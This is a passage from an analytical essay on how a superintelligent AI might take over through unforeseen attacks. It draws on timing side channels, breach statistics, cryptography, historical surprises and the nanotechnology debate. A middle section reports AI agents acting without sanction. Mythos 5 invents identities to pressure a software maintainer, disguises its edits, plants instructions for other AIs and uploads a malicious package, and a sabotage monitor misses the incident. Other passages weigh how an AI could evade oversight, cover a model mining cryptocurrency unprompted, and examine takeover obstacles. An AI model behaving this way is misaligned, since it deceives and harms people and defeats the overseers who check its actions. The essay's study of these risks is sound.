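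In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can find a secret key by timing the computer that uses it. In a simple version of RSA, a common encryption method, the computer works through the key one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. An attacker who times many decryptions can work out the digits without factoring the large number on which RSA's security depends.

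Other activity on the computer hides these tiny delays, but averaging many measurements reveals them. The random error in an average of n measurements is about σ/√n, where σ is the typical error in one. Suppose the extra step takes 1 microsecond and a single measurement is off by about 100 microseconds. After a million measurements, the error in the average is 100/1,000, or 0.1 microseconds, which is small enough to make the extra step easy to detect. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's key over a local network with roughly a million requests.

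In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that affected the processors in most of the world's computers. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in a small, fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own reads. Processors had worked this way for more than 20 years, and engineers who had checked their software line by line had assumed that discarded work left no traces.

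These attacks are strong evidence that attackers can win through something the defender's model omits, but much weaker evidence that attackers use facts nobody knows. Every engineer knew that computation takes time. A cryptographer who read Kocher's complete plan in 1995 would have seen that it could work, so defenders had left the route off their list even though they could have understood it. Some people had even listed a close relative of it. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the room, and that one could read the message from them. Spectre is a less clear case, because chip makers keep their designs secret and few programmers knew in detail what the processors did.

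Defenders can also add the missing quantity to their model once they know about it. Careful programmers now write cryptographic code so that its running time does not depend on the key. Attackers can still use whatever the new model omits, and researchers keep finding further channels, such as the power light in Yudkowsky and Soares's quiz show. But researchers found most of these attacks, and criminals, who have easier ways to break in, have made little known use of Spectre.

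### How most break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from late 2024 to late 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of cases. Phishing accounted for 16 percent, stolen or misused login details for 13, and invented stories that won a victim's trust for 6. Human behavior, such as falling for a trick or making a mistake, played a part in 62 percent of breaches.

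The novelty could in principle lie in the software flaws. Some are "zero-days", which the attacker exploits before the defenders know about them. Others are old flaws that the victim never fixed, and there are many of those. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

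People often quote a figure from the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly found to be under attack in a period by the number of flaws published in the same period. The result is not the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit, since attacks on a flaw may begin years after its publication. The ratio was 2.7 percent in late 2023, and it fell because publication grew much faster than exploitation. In the first half of 2026, publication grew by 45 percent and exploitation by 10 percent.

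Other ways of counting give different answers. The table combines Garrity's figures with later or narrower counts from Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

| Count | Exploited flaws | Published flaws | Ratio |
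|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026, flaws of any age | 495 | about 35,000 | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, 2026 up to November, flaws of any age | 1,363 | over 100,000 | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, only flaws published in 2025 | 422 | over 40,000 | 1% |
| US government list, 2026 to date | 283 | over 84,000 | 0.3% |

A defender can conclude from any of these rows that most published flaws will not matter much, but none of the rows measures how often attackers rely on something new. A better measure of that is the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of official publication, which was 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives 28.96 percent for 2025, and quotes Garrity's warning that some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories. The true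 share of zero-days is therefore lower.

Attackers also exploit flaws that defenders had plenty of time to fix. VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of these, 422 were published that year, so just over half had been public since 2024 or earlier.

Multiplying 31 percent by 23 percent gives a rough estimate that about 7 percent of breaches begin with a flaw the defenders had not heard of. The estimate is rough because it applies a share of flaws to a number of breaches, and attackers can use one new flaw against thousands of companies or just one. Even these flaws are rarely mysterious, and a programmer can usually see what is wrong as soon as somebody points to the line of code. A third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in the software that runs websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress.

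AI had not made criminals much more inventive by late 2025. Verizon found criminals using AI to choose targets and write malware, but less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques with at most one known example. The median technique had 55 known examples. Attackers have also shown no special interest so far in flaws that researchers found with AI. Of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity could identify, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent.

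These figures cover only attacks that were detected, so they may miss the best ones. Most of the attackers also wanted money. In healthcare, Verizon found a financial motive in 99 percent of breaches. A thief who finds one hospital well protected can try another, and has little reason to pay for a new method. An AI attempting to take over the world can't switch to an easier target. The figures refute the claim that attackers usually need something new, but they are a poor guide to what an unusually able attacker would do against an unusually careful defender.

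### Weaknesses in trusted cryptography

Cryptographers are among the most careful defenders in any field. The encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved are hard. People trust that they are hard largely because decades of attempts to solve them have failed.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods.

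Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed such a discovery two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how practical an attack would be.

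The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The US standards agency approved those standards in 2024 to resist future quantum computers. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should complete the most urgent changes by the start of 2031.

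A different result, which Anthropic published on November 30, does concern two of the newer standards. Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet* explains that this attack is only theoretical. Against keys of the size people use, it is slower than known attacks. The article also addresses an unproven rumor that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a common form of today's encryption.

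The December discovery weakens a common reason for trusting a field, which is that many able people have looked for a weakness and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they have searched. As a crude model, suppose that each year of search has the same unknown chance of success, and that we begin with no idea what that chance is. After n years of failure, the probability that another m years' worth of search succeeds is m/(n + m + 1). After 50 years of failure, one more year has a 1/52 chance of success, or about 2 percent. If AI can do 50 years' worth of searching in a single year, the chance in that year is 50/101, or about 50 percent.

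The model exaggerates the danger wherever we have positive reasons to think a problem is hard. But it shows why a long record can reassure us about the next human attacker but much less about an AI. The same is true of any other system that people consider safe because nobody has yet found a way to break it.

A mathematical weakness still differs from the tenth-century air conditioner, because a mathematician can check the argument for it step by step. By that standard, a new way to break a cipher, however surprising, is closer to an unlisted route than to an undiscovered one, as long as the argument is short and clear enough for people to follow.

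Breaking a cipher also falls far short of a takeover. In this case, people directed the search and reported the result, and no AI is known to have used it against anyone. Reading or forging messages could get an attacker into many systems, but the attacker would still have to use those systems to take over. A replacement for the cipher was already available because cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers. A defense against one danger can also work against an unforeseen one if both depend on the same weakness.

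### What misbehaving AI systems have done

AI systems have now attacked real targets without anyone asking them to, and there are records of the routes they chose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

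In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

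All of these methods were familiar. Swindlers have used invented supporters for centuries. The most recent trick is planting instructions for an AI to obey, which security researchers have discussed since 2022. Ordinary precautions also stopped the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

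Familiar methods worked better in another set of tests. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched the fictional target's.

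None of these routes lay outside human understanding. This is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because these models learned about hacking largely from human writing and known methods could beat their targets. Anthropic began its wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, by looking for signs of internet access, which an unfamiliar attack over the internet would also have left. Starting this way made it less likely that investigators would miss attacks because they recognize only the kinds they already know. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

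The investigators had more trouble understanding why the models did it. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage. The monitor would have missed this incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A defender can therefore know every method an attacker uses and still fail to recognize that an attack is under way.

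### The fall of Tenochtitlan

The soldier in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about magic sticks is an Aztec, and the Spanish conquest of Mexico seems at first to support them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital and one of the largest cities in the world.

The Spaniards' weapons were new to the Aztecs, and their steel swords and armor gave them a large advantage at close quarters. But the Spaniards already had these weapons and armor in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds of them in one night. The Aztecs also learned quickly, dodging from side to side to avoid gunfire, fixing captured swords to long poles for use against horses, and driving stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish ships.

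Two large changes came between that defeat and the victory a year later. Smallpox reached the city in the autumn of 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Cortés also returned with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Together they cut off the city's food and water.

Smallpox is the only one of these causes that was beyond the Aztecs' understanding, and the Spaniards didn't understand it either. They had no germ theory and did not plan the epidemic. The epidemic shows that something neither side understands can help decide a war, but not that an attacker can win by understanding what the defender doesn't. An AI that did understand such a disease could use it on purpose, which would make the danger greater than this precedent suggests.

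The alliances, by contrast, were the kind of politics the Aztecs practiced themselves, since their own empire had begun as an alliance of three cities. The weapons arguably made the alliances possible, because the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés first and joined him after seeing what his soldiers could do. Nobody can therefore neatly divide the credit between weapons and diplomacy. Still, the Aztecs would have learned more about how they would lose from a warning about their resentful neighbors than from a description of the guns. Karnofsky's AIs recruit human allies, which makes them closer to the real Cortés than an AI with magic sticks is.

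### The magnetic mine

Germany surprised the British navy in the autumn of 1939 with a new kind of mine. The usual sea mine floated on a cable and exploded when a ship struck it, so minesweepers cut the cable to clear it. The German mine lay on the seabed and exploded when it sensed the magnetic field of a steel ship overhead. Sweepers had no cable to cut, and ships sank in channels that the navy had just cleared.

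Defenders overlooked the magnetism of ships in the same way they overlooked the timing of computers. Sailors had known for centuries that iron disturbs a compass, and Britain had even laid magnetic mines in 1918, but in 1939 its defenses were built around mines that explode on contact. That November, a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on mudflats in the Thames estuary, where the tide left it exposed. A naval officer, John Ouvry, took it apart, and within months the British were canceling their ships' magnetic fields with electric coils and sweeping the mines with electrified cables.

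The surprise sank many ships but did not decide the war. Britain survived because it could withstand the losses, got hold of a specimen, and had time to use it. None of these would have helped against an attack that won at the first blow. The atomic bomb is closer to such an attack, although the side that used it in 1945 was already winning. Someone who expects an AI to win by technical surprise should therefore explain both why the defenders would be surprised and why they would not recover.

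### When an attacker needs something new

Finding a new method takes money or effort, and an attacker has little reason to look for one while the old methods work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a known trick costs $1,000 to try and works 5 percent of the time, so each success costs $20,000 on average. A new flaw costs $500,000 to find and works 80 percent of the time, so each success costs $625,000 on average. The attacker should keep using the known trick until defenders push its success rate below 1,000/625,000, or 0.16 percent.

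Most defenders are far from that point. Verizon found that correcting half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months. Attackers also get information about new flaws for free. Clubic reports that VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, and the first attempt to exploit them came an hour and 40 minutes later. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March.

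Attackers do use new methods against better defenses. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. It used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not known about, but it also used one that Microsoft had fixed in 2008 and a standard password built into the control software. Even a well-resourced attacker facing a difficult target relied partly on known weaknesses.

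AI can change this calculation by making new methods cheaper. If finding the flaw in the invented example cost $50,000 instead, the new method would be the better buy once the known trick's success rate fell below 1.6 percent. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, and Garrity thinks that for now this helps them more than it helps attackers. The calculation assumes that failure costs only money. An AI that would be shut down after one failed attempt should weigh its chance of success more heavily than its expenses, and might choose a new method even if a known one were far cheaper.

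A takeover would require many steps, and an attacker needs a new method only at the steps where defenders can stop the known ones. An AI could steal passwords or get money with methods that work every day. Holding a base against governments that want to destroy it would be harder, because armies and police forces have long experience of stopping people who try. For that, the AI would need overwhelming skill or numbers with ordinary methods, or a method the defenders had not prepared for.

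## How far known science limits an unknown attack

A new method of attack still has to obey the laws of nature. A defender who can't list the possible attacks might therefore rule out many of them at once by finding a limit that applies to any attacker, however clever. The protection this gives depends on what supports the limit. People say "nobody could do that" about things that have been mathematically proven impossible, would break a law of physics, would take too long, or would merely surprise experts.

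### Limits in order of strength

The most secure limits are those with a correct mathematical proof, because no later discovery can overturn them. *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 post, mentions one such limit on learning. On average, one bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at most halve the range of hypotheses a reasoner is considering. Picking out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about 30 bits, and even a superintelligence can't reliably do it with ten.

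Yudkowsky thinks this limit is very high. A single photograph does contain millions of bits, but a bit helps to choose between two theories only if they predict different things about it. In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball objects to Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could work out relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. For an apple near the ground, the predictions of relativity and Newton's theory differ by less than one part in a billion, and a camera with a few thousand rows of pixels can't show a difference that small. An AI might think of relativity while watching the film, but the film would give it almost no evidence that relativity was right.

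Well-tested physical laws put strong limits on an unknown attack. They rest on observation, so they could fail somewhere, but any new theory has to agree with the old one wherever people have tested it thoroughly. Conservation of energy, for example, limits how quickly an attacker could heat the oceans to boiling point. That would take about 5 × 10^26 joules, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year carries about 5 × 10^24, so an attacker who relied on that sunlight would need about a century, even if no heat escaped. This limit applies to every plan that relies on that sunlight, including plans nobody has thought of, but not to plans that use another source of energy. Most of what an attacker would want also takes far less energy than heating the oceans. Empires, for example, have conquered large parts of the world with horses.

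Practical limits are weaker, because ingenuity can sometimes reduce them. For example, no attacker can finish a five-year medical trial in a month, but a skilled one might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, and then wouldn't need to wait.

Experts' belief that something is impossible gives the least protection. They may have a good argument that falls just short of a proof, or they may only have tried and failed. In the autumn of 2026, AI tested several such beliefs.

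### Expert expectation and the AI results of 2026

The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps for two numbers of n digits. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be much faster, and within about a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that was. Scientific American uses 12 × 34 as an example. The school method multiplies each pair of digits, which takes four small multiplications, while Karatsuba's method takes three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two results from 21 leaves 10, the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Repeating this on the pieces of a long number reduces the steps from n² to about n^1.6.

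Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen did far better in 1971, and conjectured that n log n steps was the best possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most experts thought no further improvement was possible. Then, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm from an internal AI model that takes very slightly fewer steps. A summary reproduced in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* calls this probably the most shocking of the hundreds of results OpenAI released that day. Communications of the ACM had reported that no one thought multiplication could get down to roughly n steps, and that broader expectation still stands, because the new algorithm is nowhere near that.

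Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, makes up much of the computation in modern AI. The textbook method takes about n³ operations for grids with n rows and n columns. Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2025 others had brought it down to 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalog of open problems, the conjecture in August 2026 was that the true exponent is exactly 2. The entry also cites a proof that a broad family of known methods cannot get below about 2.31.

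OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October. The proof about the known methods was correct, but it covered only one family of them, so the new method must lie outside that family. A proof about one technique can easily be mistaken for a proof about the whole problem, so a defender who hears that something is provably out of reach should ask whether the proof covers every possible method or only some.

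On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that 2.25, or 9/4, is also the minimum exponent. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), explains that any exact method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 10,000, this is 500 million. The proof uses a different task, checking whether lists contain repeated entries. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes how an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many networks that do this checking into a single network smaller than any that can do the job.

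The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any value above 2. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers reading the proof noticed that it also contained a limit OpenAI had not announced, a new minimum size for general logic circuits that check a list for repeats. One of them, Ryan Williams, said the problem had been "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s.

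Other results have also either overturned or confirmed supposed limits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle multiplies by a fixed factor with every added variable. Computer scientists had long assumed it to prove that many other problems are hard. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. The proofs that start from the hypothesis are still valid, but they no longer establish limits on what anyone can compute. A startup using Claude proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009, and the proof rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already doubted.

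These cases don't give an error rate for experts. By Zvi's account, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372 groups of them, and the unsolved ones might have turned out differently. But like the weaknesses in trusted cryptography, the cases show that past failures are a poor guide to what AI will find. They also give some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep finding better methods, since the same company's AI found both the faster method and the proof that its exponent can't be improved.

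The practical effects are small so far. Zvi knows of no case in which the new way of multiplying matrices is faster in practice. For a puzzle with a million variables, and ignoring constants, the new algorithm would cut the running time from e^1,000,000 to about e^270,000, which is still far too long. Mathematics is also unusual in that a thinker can check a result without physical experiments. The model needed an average of three hours of computing per solution and no laboratory.

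### Chaotic systems

Even a perfect thinker could predict a chaotic physical system only so far ahead, because small errors in what it knows about the system grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give the weather as an example in *superintelligence is not omniscience*. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages.

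Better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little. Suppose an error doubles every day. An instrument 1,000 times as accurate then extends the forecast by only ten days, because 2^10 is about 1,000, and one a million times as accurate extends it by 20. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the error to zero, so any such forecast eventually fails. Heninger and Johnson conclude that we can prove a limit on forecasting ability, however intelligent the forecaster is.

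The unpredictability of chaotic systems rules out a kind of attack that appears in fiction, in which a superintelligence makes one remark to a stranger and correctly expects it to start a war a year later. It doesn't rule out attacks that need only statistics. A swindler who writes to 10,000 people has to know roughly how many will answer, but not which ones. Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, but that in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably.

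An attacker also doesn't have to predict everything it can influence. A commenter on their post wrote that we cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Ball's example of an unpredictable system is a dry planet that is about to get rain. Someone who wanted a river in a particular valley there could dig a channel, even if, as Ball argues, no intelligence could say exactly where the planet's rivers will run in 50 years without waiting to see.

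Steering takes repeated corrections, however, so the attacker has to stay in contact with whatever it is steering. Another commenter suggested that if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. This is speculative. Heninger and Johnson discuss chaos in single nerve cells, but that doesn't show that people's decisions are chaotic. If the suggestion is right, though, cutting off communication would work against forms of manipulation that nobody has identified.

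### The dispute over nanotechnology

Most of the argument about practical limits has been about nanotechnology. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what very small machines could do if they were built atom by atom. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains the idea with Lego. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and hoping the right ones stick together. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins preassembled sets of bricks. Drexler's method, called mechanosynthesis, would put each brick exactly where the designer wants it.

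Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyze rather than the best ones. The computers in the book work by sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 their behavior was easier to calculate than that of electronics. Four years later, Drexler and Ralph Merkle estimated that a better design would give off one ten-thousandth as much heat per operation. The book also sketched a robot arm that would have needed millions of atoms, while a later design needed only 2,596.

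Yudkowsky's lower-bound model of 2022 relied on these calculations. Like Feynman's estimate for his cube, they concern what physics permits and don't establish how soon anyone could build it. The date of the first machine matters a great deal because Drexler estimated that the machines could double in number every hour. At that rate, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day.

It is also easy to forget whether a cautious assumption makes an estimate too high or too low. To be cautious, Drexler assumed that a single hit of radiation would disable a machine. Robert Freitas later calculated how fast such machines could overrun the planet. He gave them heavy shielding because of Drexler's assumption and treated the result as the highest possible speed, but the shielding had slowed them down. Yudkowsky and Soares correct this in a footnote, calling the figure a middling estimate and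 saying that the true minimum time could be three hours or 30 days.

They also explain why evolution would have missed such machines if they are possible. Evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at once. If a new organ needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for the combination to spread. An engineer can make all five changes together. Evolution also works mainly with proteins. Weak forces hold a protein in shape, so a small mutation can alter it without ruining it.

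Yudkowsky and Soares take this to mean that biology is far from the limits of strength. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* replies that there are different kinds of strength. A large diamond crystal withstands sudden blows less well than some protein materials, and badly joined diamond grains could crumble like sand. So the comparison shows that evolution left room for improvement, but not that diamond would be better for every part of a machine.

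titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds and who works as a computational physicist, looked in 2023 at what happened when scientists tried to build such things. Freitas and Merkle led a project in the early 2000s that planned to have factories of this kind on sale by 2030. One of their simulations dealt with the simplest task, putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and letting go.

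The main difficulty was releasing the atoms. A tool of that size can't grip by friction, so it has to bond chemically with the atoms and then break the bond without pulling them back off the surface. In simulations, this failed in four of five trials with a germanium tip and in every trial with a silicon tip. A later simulation reportedly succeeded in every trial, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools would also have tended to fuse if they touched.

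Nobody got far enough to test any of this on diamond. The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of its surface. The team then moved to silicon, where it used mechanical force to flip a switch made of atoms. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such instruments to build even a crude three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. titotal guessed that Drexler's factories would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

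In the supplement published with their book in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this sort of record by arguing that one successful design is enough even if a thousand fail, as with aircraft. They add that an AI could start with ribosomes instead of diamond. Ribosomes make proteins, which in turn build harder materials such as bone and wood, and the AI could then use each generation of tools to make a finer one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is mostly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long, though they call this a best guess.

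The guess about testing is the weakest part of the supplement's answer. Bone and wood show that proteins can produce hard materials, but not that they can put chosen atoms in chosen places. titotal had already asked how a wobbly biological tool would keep two tips from sticking together, and the supplement doesn't address this. But ten months of work by one underfunded team is weak evidence that a large effort would fail, and titotal grants that other materials might do better than diamond.

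The machines have not been built, but no one in this dispute has found a law of physics that forbids them, so the limit on them is practical. Simulation could replace some of the experiments. But according to a nanotechnology entrepreneur who responded to titotal, the work in a sufficiently accurate simulation grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much computing. That figure describes current methods, and after the autumn of 2026 it would be rash to assume that no better method exists.

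### What AlphaFold 2 settled

An earlier objection to Yudkowsky's story about proteins was that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how they fold. By Yudkowsky's account, critics asked how an AI could do this without computers the size of planets. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Computer scientists had also proved that in simplified models, finding the best shape is as hard in general as many problems with no known fast method.

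In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as many laboratory measurements. It needed far less than a planet-sized computer. Yudkowsky says people raise the objection less often now.

The critics had relied on a proof about the hardest cases, which are rare in cells because a protein that took centuries to fold would be useless. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and from comparing related proteins in different species. It didn't search through the possible shapes or simulate the folding.

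AlphaFold 2 used intelligence to get around an apparent barrier, but only by learning from an archive of protein structures that took an enormous amount of laboratory work to build. No comparable archive exists for machines made of diamond. AlphaFold 2 was also much less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and a single predicted shape doesn't show how a protein moves or whether a new one will do a particular job. Later programs design new proteins, but researchers still make and test the candidates.

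Building a machine takes more than predicting the shape of a part, because the parts have to fit, move and keep working together, and mistakes accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 100 parts and a designer has a 95 percent chance of predicting each one's behavior correctly. If the predictions are independent, the machine has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of working the first time. A designer who can test parts separately would find about five faulty ones and replace them. If the chance for each part rises to 99.9 percent, the machine has about a 90 percent chance of working the first time, with no testing.

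Yudkowsky's story requires something like the last figure, at least for the first machine. Experiments and good predictions can substitute for each other, so the dispute is about how accurate an AI's predictions could become before it runs any experiments.

### Whether a superintelligence might be weak

Ball generalizes this into an argument that a superintelligence would not be strong enough to take over. Ball still expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, and would support a ban on AI development if such a machine could master nanotechnology overnight. But Ball defines intelligence as skill at finding patterns in data, and thinks that most interesting facts about the world have to come from something other than intelligence.

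Ball illustrates the difference between intelligence and knowledge by imagining a baby with an IQ of 1,000 growing up in Aristotle's household. The child would not invent all of modern science, because it would lack the necessary observations. Much knowledge is also missing from the internet. The chipmaker TSMC keeps some of its methods secret, and others exist only in the combined habits of its staff, so no single employee could write them down.

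Ball sees four obstacles to a takeover: the AI would need capital, have to deal with systems it can't predict, lack hidden knowledge, and repeatedly face human oversight. Ball says none of these is decisive alone, but together they make takeover "highly unlikely."

In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, the blogger alont agrees that a superintelligence would not know everything, but argues that it only needs to handle the world better than people do. It would also start with far more knowledge than Aristotle's pupil had, including most of what people have published. Some discoveries come from connecting fields for the first time. The idea that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs came from a physicist who applied a technique from nuclear research to a layer of clay, and alont expects that many such connections could still be made from published work.

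alont then goes through the obstacles. AI systems have already obtained money, and one that Alibaba-affiliated researchers were training in 2026 began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. As for secrets, at least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 investigators caught nine TSMC engineers photographing confidential documents. These are good answers to the points about money and written secrets. They are less effective against Ball's point about shared habits, which nobody can photograph.

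Estimating the combined effect of the obstacles is also harder than it looks. If an AI had an even chance of overcoming each one, independently, it would overcome all four about 6 percent of the time. But the obstacles are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that could deceive its overseers could probably use the same skill to raise money and extract secrets. People might also remove some of the obstacles themselves. A company that lets an AI run its factories and laboratories has given it capital and hidden knowledge.

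The objection that research takes experiments as well as thinking is harder to answer. alont calculates that 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do 274 years' worth of thinking in a day. Suppose that a fraction s of a project consists of experiments that nothing can speed up, and that AI does the rest k times faster. The whole project then goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. On alont's figures, k is 100,000. The table applies this formula to a project that would otherwise take 60 years, which is titotal's minimum for nanotechnology.

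| Share of the project that is unavoidable experiment | Speedup | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 30 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 6 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 7 months |

Making the AI think another thousand times faster would hardly change any of these numbers. Intelligence has diminishing returns in this sense for every attacker, but attackers differ in the share of time they spend waiting for experiments. A better thinker wastes fewer experiments and learns more from each one, and anyone with enough equipment can run many at once. Nobody knows how small the share could become for nanotechnology. It is probably already small for attacks that use software or persuasion, where a trial may take seconds.

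Ball's own policy advice, if followed, would weaken this limit. Ball has argued for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, because predictions are of little use until someone tests them. These laboratories would speed up medicine and materials science for everyone, but an AI that gained control of them would no longer have to build its own.

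## Whether detailed scenarios improve or distort judgment

People who study a dispute like the one over nanotechnology still have to judge how likely a takeover is. Psychologists have found that judgments of likelihood depend a good deal on how an event is described. A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, but people also give too little weight to possibilities that nobody mentions.

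### How detail makes a story more convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one of two questions. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983.

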